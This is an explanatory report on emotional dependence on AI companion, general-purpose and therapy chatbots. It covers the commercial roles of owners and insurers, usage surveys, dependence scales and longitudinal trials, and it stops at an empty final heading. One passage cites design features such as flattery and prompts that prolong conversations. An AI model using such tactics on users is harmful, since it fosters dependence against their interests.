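# Emotional dependence on proprietary AI companions and the commercial interests of the companies and insurers behind them

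## The products, their owners and who pays for them

Millions of people now use chatbots, computer programs that converse in ordinary language, for comfort, company and advice about their mental health. Private companies own most of these systems. Clinicians, parents and lawmakers worry that some users become emotionally dependent, meaning that they rely on a chatbot for support, find it hard to give up, and suffer distress or impairment as a result. Financial incentives are another concern, because a company may earn more from users who cannot bring themselves to leave, and a health insurer may save money by offering a program instead of paying for a clinician.

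People confided in a computer long before any of these companies existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly repeats patients' words back to them. ELIZA searched each typed sentence for key words, swapped the pronouns and returned the result as a question or a stock phrase, without any representation of what the words meant. In a sample conversation in KFF Health News' *An AI Chatbot May Be Your Next Therapist*, a woman types that her boyfriend made her come there, and the program turns her sentence into a question. When she types that she is unhappy, it asks whether coming there will help her not to be unhappy.

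Students treated ELIZA as a real therapist, which frightened Weizenbaum, who had built it and thought of it as "a party trick". Ten years later, he wrote that his own secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. He also wrote that some psychiatrists saw it as the beginning of automatic psychotherapy. Weizenbaum expected later programs to talk far better than ELIZA, but he objected that a computer's experiences would never be human and that it would not know loneliness in any sense people understand. Still, he had published how ELIZA worked, and he had no business that gained from people returning to it.

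### Four kinds of product

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or adopted for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship, romance or comfort. One current example is Character.AI, where users create or talk to characters such as invented people, celebrities and anime figures. Robb, a researcher at the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, calls it the most popular companion platform among teenagers. The company closed open-ended chat to minors in November 2025, after lawsuits alleging links to teenagers' suicides.

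A general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, handles any task a user types in, and many people also take their troubles to it. The boundary between such a chatbot and a companion is therefore loose, and *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, JCOTS, rejects it as a basis for policy. JCOTS argues that the emotional risks come from the underlying language models and from design features that can appear in either product, such as flattery and prompts that prolong a conversation. This is a good argument about harm, but it is less convincing about how the companies make money, because a companion's operator sells the relationship itself, while OpenAI also sells help with tasks such as spreadsheets.

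A therapy chatbot delivers or imitates psychological treatment, whether or not its maker calls it treatment. Wysa, for example, guides users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change habits of thought and action. KFF Health News reported in 2023 that such apps mostly worked like a workbook, and that teams of therapists had written the replies for Woebot, a rival app. Woebot's maker closed it in 2025. Newer therapy chatbots increasingly use language models, which generate a new reply each time, so the makers cannot read every reply in advance.

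Insurers also run their own chatbots, mostly for administrative tasks. UnitedHealthcare (2026), a large US health insurer, introduced one called Avery in March 2026. Members can use it to check their benefits, see whether the insurer has approved a claim, estimate costs, find a doctor and book appointments. At launch, about 6.5 million members of employers' plans had access, along with 160,000 members of Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people. The company planned to reach 20.5 million members by the end of the year. It markets Avery as an "AI companion", but none of the listed functions resembles friendship or counselling.

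### Owning, paying and recommending

A report that an insurer "offers" a chatbot may mean that the insurer owns the program, pays another company for it, or simply mentions it on a web page. The table shows the usual arrangement for each kind of product.

| Product | Example | Who owns it | Who pays | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | Character.AI | Character Technologies, a private company | Subscribers; other users have a free version | People who want friendship, romance or role-play |
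| General-purpose chatbot | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Subscribers, employers and schools; other users have a free version | Almost anyone, for any task, comfort included |
| Therapy chatbot | Wysa | Wysa, a private company | Mostly employers, insurers and health services | The employees, members and patients of those organisations |
| Insurer's assistant | Avery | UnitedHealthcare | UnitedHealthcare, out of its revenue from premiums | Members of its health plans |

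A chatbot's owner, its payers and the people who recommend it have different powers. The owner is usually also the platform operator, the company that runs the service and decides how the chatbot behaves. It keeps the records and can change or withdraw the product. A payer, such as a private insurer, an employer's plan or a public programme like Medicare, pays for care on a patient's behalf and decides whether to fund a chatbot, a clinician or both. Someone who recommends a chatbot, such as a school counsellor, may have no financial stake in it and still lead people to trust it more than the evidence justifies.

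It helps to distinguish owning a chatbot from paying for or recommending one. In 2023, KFF Health News warned that insurers might be tempted to offer chatbots to meet mental health parity, the US rule against restricting mental health care more than comparable physical care. That warning was about paying and recommending, which an insurer could do without owning any of the software. UnitedHealthcare owns Avery outright, but we can infer little from that about whether it will pay for a therapist.

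One company can also combine these roles. UnitedHealthcare pays for its members' care, and it says Avery helps guide them towards more affordable care from clinicians under contract with it. A member who looks for a therapist through Avery therefore gets the list from the company that will pay much of the bill. That is a reason to watch how such an assistant ranks its results, although helping a member find a therapist is very different from having a chatbot treat them.

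### Closed-source and open-weight systems

All four products in the table are closed-source, so only the owner can inspect, change or run the model, read its standing instructions or search its records. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are adjusted during training until the model predicts plausible text. In a closed-source service, these numbers stay on machines the owner controls. When a user sends a message to those machines, the company's software adds instructions that the user normally does not see, such as what tone to use or what to remember. The model then produces a reply, and the company can keep a copy of the exchange. Outside researchers can send messages and study the replies, but they cannot check whether the model is the same one that answered a week earlier.

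The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can download them, run the model and keep the copy permanently, and the developer cannot later alter that copy. This matters to someone who has grown attached to a particular chatbot's manner. But "open-weight" describes only the model, not the service around it. If a company runs an open-weight model behind its own app, with private instructions and records, the app's users are hardly better off than users of ChatGPT.

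Publishing the weights does not make a model easy to understand, either. JCOTS points out that it is often hard or impossible, even for developers, to know how a language model produced a given reply. Secrecy is a separate problem that owners could reduce. According to JCOTS, commercial chatbots currently lack independent, verifiable safety testing and incident reporting. Outsiders who want to know how a chatbot affects people must mostly question users, run their own experiments, or work with what the companies choose to release.

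### How researchers score symptoms and test treatments

Trials of therapy chatbots often rely on two short questionnaires, the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety. The PHQ-9 has nine questions about the past two weeks, on topics including low mood, sleep, appetite, concentration and thoughts of death or self-harm. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total of 0 to 27. By convention, mild depression starts at 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20. Clinicians commonly treat a change of five points as large enough to matter to the patient. The GAD-7 has seven questions scored the same way, for a total of 0 to 21, with mild, moderate and severe anxiety starting at 5, 10 and 15.

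Neither questionnaire measures dependence. A user's PHQ-9 score could fall from 16 to 9, a real improvement, while they became unable to get through an evening without the app.

A fall in scores also proves little by itself, since people tend to seek help when they feel worst and many then improve anyway. In a randomised trial, researchers let chance decide which participants receive the chatbot, so that the two groups are alike on average in everything else. If a later difference between them is larger than luck would produce, it can be attributed to the chatbot. Surveys do not assign people at random, so the groups they compare may already differ in other ways. The Jed Foundation, a US charity for young people's mental health, found that students who turned to AI in emotional distress reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts. Its head of research, Kayla Anderson, said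 in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that the data cannot show whether AI use contributes to the distress or distress leads students to AI.

A trial's results also depend on what the comparison group receives. With a waiting-list control, that group receives nothing during the study and gets the chatbot afterwards. This design costs little and seems fair to the participants, but it exaggerates the treatment's benefit, because people on a waiting list know they are missing something and may put off seeking other help. Most importantly for insurance, such a trial cannot show the effects of substitution, when a person uses a chatbot in place of human care they would otherwise have received. Testing that requires a comparison group that sees a clinician.

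### How many people use chatbots for support

The most reliable figures for US adults come from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49 percent use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. In August 2024, 33 percent said they used chatbots, in response to a slightly different question. Ten percent use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4 percent for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five has sought emotional support or advice from chatbots.

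Most people who seek emotional support from AI seem to use products that weren't built for it. In the same survey, 44 percent of adults used ChatGPT and 3 percent used Character.AI. Even if every Character.AI user went there for comfort, most of the people seeking support would still be getting it elsewhere. The Jed Foundation and its partner Surgo Health found a similar pattern among people aged 13 to 24. Twelve percent had used generative AI for their mental health, and 69 percent of those had used tools not designed for the purpose.

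Other polls of adults give much higher numbers, apparently largely because they asked about more uses. In September 2025, Verasight's *Roughly three-quarters have never turned to AI for mental-health support* put the share who had ever used AI for mental health or emotional support at 22 percent, half of them within the past month. A poll by Elon University and The Washington Post, reported by Newsday, reached 27 percent by counting "personal, emotional or social queries", which included entertainment and romantic chat. JCOTS credits Pew with a figure of 14 percent for companionship and emotional support together, which looks like the sum of Pew's 10 and 4 percent. Since one person can do both, the combined share lies between 10 and 14 percent. Use may be more common in Britain, where the UK's AI Security Institute found, according to JCOTS, that about a third of respondents had used chatbots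 for emotional support within a year.

Teenagers use chatbots more than adults do, and surveys of them have the same problem of wording. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, found that 64 percent used chatbots, 16 percent had used them for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), based on a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026, found that 67 percent had used chatbots. Of the children who used AI of any kind, 37 percent had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or roughly a third of all children in that age range. A child who once asked AI about a quarrel with a friend would count towards that 37 percent, but might well answer no to Pew's question about emotional support or advice.

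The highest figure comes from the Jed Foundation's newest survey and deserves the least weight, because the students surveyed were not a random sample of the country. NPR reported that 90 percent of some 5,500 students had used a chatbot, nearly two-thirds of them both for schoolwork and for company or relief from stress. *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that the students came from 21 schools and school districts already enrolled with the foundation.

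The best evidence for the trend is a pair of similar surveys conducted a year apart by the research organisation RAND. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. According to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), 19.2 percent had sought a chatbot's advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1 percent. About 43 percent of these users did so at least monthly, and 63 percent had told nobody.

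Almost the same share of young people, 19.8 percent, had received counselling from a professional. In the survey, young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely to use chatbots for it. At least some of them therefore use chatbots in addition to human care, and the similar shares are not evidence that chatbots are replacing therapists.

None of these surveys establishes how many users are dependent, which is harder to measure than use, and none examines the finances. They leave open whether using these systems makes people dependent on them, and whether the owners and payers profit from that dependence or from withholding human care.

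## What emotional dependence means and how it is measured

Counting dependent users requires a definition that distinguishes them from people who are only heavy users. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for support, having difficulty giving it up, and experiencing distress or impairment as a result. No professional body has settled on this wording, and researchers distinguish dependence from heavy use in different ways.

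Frequent use refers only to how long or how often a person uses a companion. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) define emotional reliance as the extent to which people turn to an AI for support and for help managing their feelings. Attachment is a bond with one particular figure, so an attached user would not accept a different companion, even one that was equally kind. Addiction is a clinical idea centered on loss of control, in which the person keeps going despite harm and fails when they try to stop.

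Psychiatrists work from two main manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM and the World Health Organization's ICD. Neither lists chatbot dependence or addiction as a disorder, and frequent use, reliance and attachment are not disorders either. The nearest recognised diagnoses are gambling disorder, which is in both manuals, and gaming disorder, which only the ICD fully recognises. A diagnosis of gaming disorder requires that a person lose control over gaming, put it before other activities and continue despite harm, normally for at least a year. The DSM also has dependent personality disorder, but that describes a long-standing need for other people to provide care and make decisions.

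Some researchers have nonetheless adapted the symptoms of drug addiction to chatbot use. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) warns that this can label ordinary behaviour as an illness. Because chatbot dependence has no diagnosis of its own, a therapist who treats someone for it will usually record anxiety or depression instead, so medical records can't be used to measure how common it is.

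### Attachment theory applied to companions

Psychologists developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers, and later extended it to partners, pets and objects. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that users of AI companions show all four standard markers of attachment. They try to stay close to the companion, feel distress when they lose it, turn to it for comfort (a "safe haven"), and draw enough security from it to get on with the rest of their lives (a "secure base").

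Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. De Freitas calls companions "hyper attachment" objects because they are always available and seem empathetic and approving, a combination few people can offer. Much of this evidence comes from his own studies of active Replika users, which exclude people who had stopped using the app.

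The four markers also show how a person can be attached to a companion without being dependent on it. Someone may be deeply attached and, because of that attachment, find it easier to phone a friend or apply for a job. De Freitas contrasts this kind of security with an anxious pattern, in which an unreliable figure leads a person to seek more and more reassurance. He acknowledges that the evidence for companions as a secure base is weaker than for the other three markers, and this marker matters most for deciding whether a bond does any harm.

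### How researchers build a scale

Most measurement relies on questionnaires. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) developed a new one in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*. They interviewed 52 people who had an emotional relationship with a chatbot, 35 of whom described it as a romance. They sorted the interviewees' remarks into 48 themes and wrote 51 statements for users to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). Three experts then judged the statements for relevance and clarity, and the team dropped two of the statements.

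Next the team surveyed 673 chatbot users in China. Of these, 474 saw their chatbot as a confidant, friend, partner or relative, and the team split them at random into two halves. In the first half, the researchers looked for groups of statements that people tended to answer alike, a technique called exploratory factor analysis. Twenty statements survived, in four groups of five:

- Emotional realism: "I believe the AI genuinely cares about me."
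- Separation anxiety: the user would be heartbroken if an update left the AI unable to recognise them.
- Emotional investment: the user often tells the AI about their daily life, or comforts it when it seems upset.
- Romantic intimacy: "I enjoy having intimate interactions with the AI."

The researchers tested the four groups of statements on the second half of the sample, whose answers had not been used to select the statements. The four groups fitted these answers acceptably, and much better than a single group did. The researchers also calculated Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people's answers to the different statements rise and fall together. It was 0.905, well above the usual minimum of 0.7.

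A consistent scale can still measure the wrong thing, so Chen and colleagues compared the scores with other answers. People who saw the chatbot as a tool or assistant averaged 2.23, those who saw it as a confidant 3.59, and those who saw it as a friend, partner or relative 4.17. Among the emotionally involved users, scores correlated at 0.44 with the share of their conversations that was emotional but only 0.27 with daily time spent (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one), so hours of use are a poor substitute for asking about feelings.

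Agreeing with any of the scale's 20 statements raises the score, a weakness because someone inclined to agree with anything will score high. The team had removed every statement where agreement would lower the score, such as one calling the AI just a program, because those statements clustered together regardless of their subject.

The scale measures bonding, and none of its statements covers failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep or neglected friends. High scorers also tended to report that talking to the AI made their lives more meaningful and hopeful. A clinician could not infer from a high score that a patient was dependent on the chatbot, let alone harmed by it.

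### When people and scales disagree

Other scales ask about dependence directly. Milton and colleagues gave statements from several of them to 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly. They also asked whether the participants considered themselves dependent, and 74 said they did. Yet these 74 mostly rejected the statements designed to detect dependence. At least half gave the lowest rating to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots". The median answer among the 74 to "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots" was 2 out of 4, compared with 1 among the other participants.

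Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales don't match young people's experience of dependence. In written answers, participants associated dependence with constant use, saving time, and handing over tasks such as homework and decisions. Some described emotional reliance, including one who felt they had to talk to a chatbot to feel better when anxious. But only five of the 74 participants used chatbots for anything like companionship, and the researchers had recruited partly through a newsletter for interns, who may be especially likely to associate dependence with work.

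People can depend on AI practically, like a programmer who can no longer write code unaided, or emotionally, like someone who can't calm down without a chatbot. At least one newer scale, the LLM-D12, scores the two separately. A survey that only asks people whether they depend on AI will combine the two and probably overstate emotional dependence.

### Reliance and overreliance in real conversations

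Researchers can also look at what users type. Nguyen and colleagues did this, defining overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. They refused to define it by quantity because that would mean deciding how much comfort from an AI is too much. They record harm separately, and only when the conversation links it to the chatbot, so a user's mention of a painful divorce does not count by itself.

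The researchers studied conversations with Character.AI or Replika that adults had donated. After removing pure role-play, they had 114 transcripts from 110 people. Three to five coders checked each transcript for 14 behaviours, and the researchers kept only the labels that a majority supported. At least one behaviour appeared in 63.2 percent of the transcripts, but in only 9.8 percent of users' messages. Five transcripts contained about 61 percent of the marked messages. Signs of harm appeared in 12 transcripts, or 10.5 percent.

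The 63.2 percent is not the share of users who are overreliant, because it includes behaviours that Nguyen and colleagues say are not harmful in themselves. The two most common, confiding details of one's private life and treating the AI as a real companion, are of this kind and together made up 62 percent of everything the coders marked. The behaviours closest to their definition were rare: five transcripts contained a claim that the AI was uniquely understanding or irreplaceable, five contained a remark about needing other people less, and one contained an account of returning compulsively.

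That last figure may be low because of the data. Only 63 people's histories had usable dates, and half of those covered less than about two and a half hours, which is little time for a compulsion to return to show up. The participants also volunteered their chats, and people with the most to hide may have kept theirs private. One of the researchers, De Choudhury, sits on OpenAI's expert council on well-being, although the study examined other companies' products.

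### Estimates of how many users are dependent

The best-known estimate comes from ChatGPT's operator, OpenAI. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.15 percent of weekly users and 0.03 percent of messages showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". The technology newsletter Platformer set this against ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users at the time; 0.15 percent of 800 million is 1.2 million people.

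ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (IT之家, 2026). The same share would now mean 1.8 million people, but this is only an illustration, because OpenAI had already changed how the model responds to attached users when it published the estimate, and it gave no new figure in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

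The available figures range from about 1 in 700 users to most of a sample, largely because they count different things.

| Source | Group | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT's weekly users | 0.15% | Possible heightened attachment, as estimated by the company |
| Milton and colleagues | 290 regular users aged 18 to 25 | 26% | People who call themselves dependent, for any purpose |
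| Nguyen and colleagues | 114 donated companion transcripts | 63% | At least one of 14 behaviours, including confiding |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The same transcripts | 14% | Looking to the AI for comfort or closeness |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The same transcripts | 1% | Returning compulsively |
| Chen and colleagues | 52 interviewees with an existing bond | 81% | Relying on the AI to manage everyday emotions |

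Only OpenAI's figure covers a whole user base, and it is also the hardest to check. The company distinguishes healthy engagement from exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, which is close to a definition of dependence. But a system that analyzes messages can detect these effects only when users mention them. The figure also covers a single week, and the number of users affected at some point in a year could be much larger.

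OpenAI acknowledges that its system raises some false alarms and that its estimates "may change materially". Because the condition is so rare, small errors can greatly distort the estimate. Suppose 1,000 in every million users are dependent, and a classifier (a program that sorts conversations into categories) finds 800 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.07 percent of the other users, or about 700 people, the estimate is 0.15 percent. The estimate would also be 0.15 percent if three times as many users, 3,000 in every million, were dependent and the classifier found half of them with no false alarms.

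To tell these possibilities apart, an outsider would need clinicians to independently judge a random sample of conversations, including ones the classifier had not flagged. OpenAI holds the conversations and the classifier. It reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time, but they were judging the model's replies, not whether users were attached.

Researchers can run better checks when a company cooperates. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes an earlier analysis of roughly 3 million ChatGPT voice conversations. The researchers surveyed 4,076 of the users and compared their answers with the classifiers' results. OpenAI did not mention such a comparison when it announced the 0.15 percent estimate.

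### Three test cases

A housebound widow who talks to an AI companion for two hours a day and feels better for it uses it heavily, relies on it and may well be attached to it. A screening rule based on hours would flag her, but she is not dependent, because nothing in this description suggests distress or impairment. She might grieve if the company closed the app, as she would for a pet, but grief alone does not make a bond unhealthy. She would be dependent if she began refusing her daughter's visits in order to keep talking to the companion.

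A student who spends five minutes a night with a companion but panics whenever it is offline is a more worrying case. If this happens repeatedly, the student meets all three parts of the definition despite using the chatbot little. Milton and colleagues likewise found that people who called themselves dependent used chatbots more often than others but did not clearly differ in session length. An operator would also find the student's panic hard to detect, because the student can't send messages while the companion is offline. A clinician would still want to know whether the panic was a symptom of an existing anxiety disorder that now centered on the companion.

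The third person relies on a weekly session with a human therapist. The definition mentions only chatbots, so a fair test has to substitute "therapist". Most patients look forward to the session but still work, sleep and make decisions between appointments, so they would not meet the definition. A patient who could not make any decisions until the next session would meet it. People can become dependent on a person as well as on a program, and therapists learn to watch for this.

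One objection is that relying on support is normal. People rely on spouses, friends and priests for decades, and nobody measures their overreliance. Nguyen and colleagues ask who gets to decide when reliance becomes a problem, and note that the label may be hardest on people who have few other sources of support. A warning that interrupts a supportive relationship can itself do harm.

The usual reply is that good therapy aims to end. A therapist and patient agree on goals and practise skills for use outside sessions, and the therapist is supposed to stop when the patient no longer needs or benefits from treatment. A companion app normally has no aim of ending and no planned last session. This reply is strong when a company presents its chatbot as treatment, but weaker for companions in general, because friendships don't aim to end either and some people with lasting illnesses need support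 for life.

The idea of a secure base offers a better test because it applies to therapists, friends and chatbots alike. Good support leaves people at least as able as before to cope, make decisions and spend time with others when it is absent. To apply this test, researchers have to follow the same users over months and ask about their lives away from the screen, so a single questionnaire or a transcript is not enough.

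## What the studies show about companion use, dependence and well-being

Several research teams have followed chatbot users for weeks or months, and some have randomly assigned who talked to a chatbot and about what. In experiments, talking to a companion often relieves loneliness, at least briefly, but in surveys the people who use companions most tend to be lonelier. Much of this apparent conflict comes from the difference between what researchers assigned at random and what they only observed.

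### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Seven of the researchers worked at the MIT Media Lab and the other four at OpenAI.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant a way of talking to the chatbot (text, a neutral voice, or an "engaging" voice instructed to be more expressive) and one of three kinds of topic. Some participants could discuss anything they liked. Others received a daily prompt that was either personal, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, or impersonal, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. The researchers compared the nine resulting groups on loneliness, contact with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence. The dependence questionnaire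 covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and feeling a need for it.

Loneliness fell slightly over the month and so did contact with other people, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Because every group in their trial used ChatGPT, the results can show how one way of using it compares with another, but not whether using it is better or worse than not using it.

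In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, personal conversations produced slightly less emotional dependence than open-ended ones, but the difference faded among people who chatted for longer. The same analysis linked personal conversations to slightly more loneliness.

The team no longer found these differences in a later version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions. A weakness in the first analysis may explain the change. It adjusted for how many minutes a day people chatted, but the assigned topic affected those minutes, which averaged 6.0 in open-ended conversations and 5.1 in personal ones. Someone who chats for six minutes is typical of the open-ended group but more talkative than average for the personal group. Adjusting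 for minutes therefore compares different kinds of people, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

Neither the topic nor the voice made a detectable difference to dependence within four weeks, but the participants were barely dependent to begin with. After the first week they averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, and 71.5 percent had never used a companion app. Topic and voice may matter more for people who are already attached.

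### A shift in preference towards AI

At the start and end of the same month-long trial, participants said whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. The original paper did not analyse their answers, but *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sets.

| Assigned topic | Preference for a human | Preference for an AI |
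|---|---|---|
| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Open-ended | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

The people who discussed history and technology serve as a comparison group because topics were assigned at random. Their preferences barely changed, so personal conversation with the chatbot probably caused the shift in the other groups. The season or daily use of ChatGPT alone cannot easily explain it.

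Shi and colleagues explain the shift as path dependence, meaning that an early choice makes the same choice more likely later. For example, a worker complains about a colleague while asking a chatbot for help with a tense email. The chatbot replies sympathetically, so the worker thinks better of AI as a listener and takes the next complaint to it too. The worker was not looking for a companion, which is why the team thinks that rules covering only companion apps miss most of the people affected.

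The evidence for the later steps is much weaker. Participants stated a preference, but nobody checked whether they later confided in friends less often. People who have just spent a month discussing personal matters with an AI may also favour it because it is familiar or because they have guessed what the researchers want to know. The trial did measure contact with other people, and the revised analysis found that the assigned topic had no significant effect on it.

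Shi and colleagues are also not quite right to say that the chatbots had no special emotional design, because one of the three modes used a voice that the researchers had designed to be more emotionally engaging. The word "dependence" in their title also goes beyond the data, because they measured only a preference, and the trial's own dependence scores did not differ significantly between topics.

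### Why longer chats are not proof of harm

News coverage of the MIT and OpenAI trial focused on heavy users. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but individual averages ran from about 1 minute to almost 28. Whichever group they were in, participants who chose to chat longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less in contact with other people, and they reported more problematic use. The revised paper presents this as its main finding.

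Fang and colleagues required participants to chat for at least five minutes and let them choose how much longer to continue, so the people who chatted for twenty minutes may have differed from the others in many ways. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which accounts for only some of these possible differences.

Suppose two women start with the same loneliness score, and one separates from her husband in the second week. She starts talking to ChatGPT for twenty minutes every evening and ends the month lonelier than the other woman. Her case would count in the analysis as evidence that long chats go with growing loneliness, although the separation caused both. A short questionnaire also measures loneliness imprecisely, so one of two people with the same starting score may really be lonelier, and that person may be more drawn to the chatbot.

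The dependence results have a similar problem. The trial first measured dependence after a week of use, and by then some people could already have come to like the chatbot. Their early enthusiasm would then predict both longer chats and higher dependence later on.

The small amounts of time are a further reason for doubt, because an extra ten minutes a day seems unlikely to do much damage to a person's social life within a month. It is more likely that those minutes mostly reflect something about the person. But the trial is a poor guide to people who spend hours a day with a companion, since even its heaviest user averaged less than half an hour.

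### A year on Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied people who had chosen a companion platform for themselves. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after an average of twelve months. Everyone had used the platform for more than a month when they joined the study, and half had used it for more than a year.

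The team measured how intensively people used the chatbots (time spent, and how far the chatbots had become part of daily life), how much they used them for companionship, and how willing they were to confide in them. It measured well-being with six statements, covering areas such as life satisfaction, loneliness and a sense of belonging. People who used the platform intensively at the start generally still did a year later, and they also tended to confide in the chatbots more and use them more for companionship.

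People who used chatbots more intensively at the follow-up reported lower well-being than their earlier answers would predict. They also spent less time with other people in person. Both links were weak. A difference of one standard deviation in intensity (roughly the gap between an average user and one in the top sixth) was associated with well-being 0.08 standard deviations lower, equivalent to moving from the middle of the group to about the 47th percentile. Time with other people was 0.17 standard deviations lower. Well-being a year earlier predicted well-being at the follow-up far better than any chatbot-related measure did.

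In Zhang and colleagues' estimates, reduced contact with people appears to explain only a minority of the link between companion use and lower well-being, although they conclude that it is the main explanation. When they accounted for time with other people, the coefficient for intensity shrank from 0.08 to 0.06, which is about three-quarters of its original size, and was no longer statistically significant.

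The timing of the questions is a bigger difficulty, because the team asked about time spent with other people only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use and well-being. The answers could mean that companions crowd out friends and users then feel worse. They fit equally well if people become depressed, withdraw from friends and turn to Character.AI. Earlier use would be a better test because it at least came first, but it had no significant direct link with well-being a year later once the team accounted for later use. Some harm might still come from recent use and fade when people stop.

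#### People who quit and people who disappeared

Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using the platform. The researchers kept them in the main analysis and scored their use as zero on all three measures. This makes sense for time spent but is less convincing for feelings, because the intensity scale includes a question about whether the user would be sorry if the chatbots were gone. Someone who struggled to give up a companion and still misses it would get the same zero as someone who got bored. The reason for quitting also matters, because a user who left after meeting a partner would combine no use with high well-being even if the chatbot had never done any harm.

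When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 331 continuing users, however, the link between intensity and lower well-being grew slightly, from 0.08 to 0.12, so the zeros did not create it.

The loss of the other 743 people is more serious. Most could not have answered the second survey, because about 60 percent of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. The people who returned had been lighter users at the start than the original group as a whole, with lower well-being, and were more often single. Comparing the average scores in the two surveys therefore does not show whether users got worse. Life satisfaction fell from 4.99 to 4.41 on a seven-point scale, but the happier participants had been more likely to drop out.

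To correct for this, the team used a method named after the economist James Heckman. They first estimated each person's chance of returning, based on data collected at the start, including well-being, chatbot use, age and the number of tasks previously completed on Prolific. They then converted that chance into a correction term, which is largest for people who returned despite a low estimated chance, and added it to the equations for chatbot use, human contact and well-being.

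The number of completed tasks is useful here because it strongly predicted who would return but probably has little to do with how companions affect people. Even so, the correction depends on assumptions about the unmeasured reasons for leaving, and the data cannot confirm them. The study may understate the harm if users whose lives got much worse were especially likely to drop out, or overstate it if many left because their lives had improved and they no longer needed Character.AI or paid surveys.

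### A companion against word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared people who used a companion with people who did not. The researchers randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. They checked time-stamped screenshots to confirm that participants did their daily task, and both groups did it on an average of 6.6 days a week.

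Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects they reported on their relationships. The Replika users wanted company and support more than the players did after one week and after two, scoring about 1.9 on a five-point scale compared with 1.5, but this difference had disappeared by the final day. The earlier difference might mean that chatting with a companion temporarily increases the desire for company, or that it leaves a need unsatisfied.

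A trial this small could also miss a modest effect. With about 78 people in each group, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.45 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The links in the Character.AI study were far smaller than that, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

People who most wanted to connect with others at the start tended to see the chatbot Replika as more humanlike, but loneliness at the start did not predict who would see it that way. Those who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends, which they mostly described as good. Their scores on a broader questionnaire about social health showed no such pattern, so they may have perceived more benefit than they gained.

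Four weeks after the trial, the researchers asked participants whether they had kept up their daily task. According to De Freitas, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika. The researchers had predicted that Replika would be no more habit-forming than the games.

This is good evidence against the idea that companions hook almost anyone who tries them, but weaker evidence about dependence. Wordle sets a high bar for comparing daily habits because it offers one new puzzle every day, and a person can play it every morning for years without distress or impairment. The participants were also paid volunteers who had not gone looking for a companion. Most people who try gambling never develop a gambling disorder, but gambling still harms those who do.

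### Relief from loneliness

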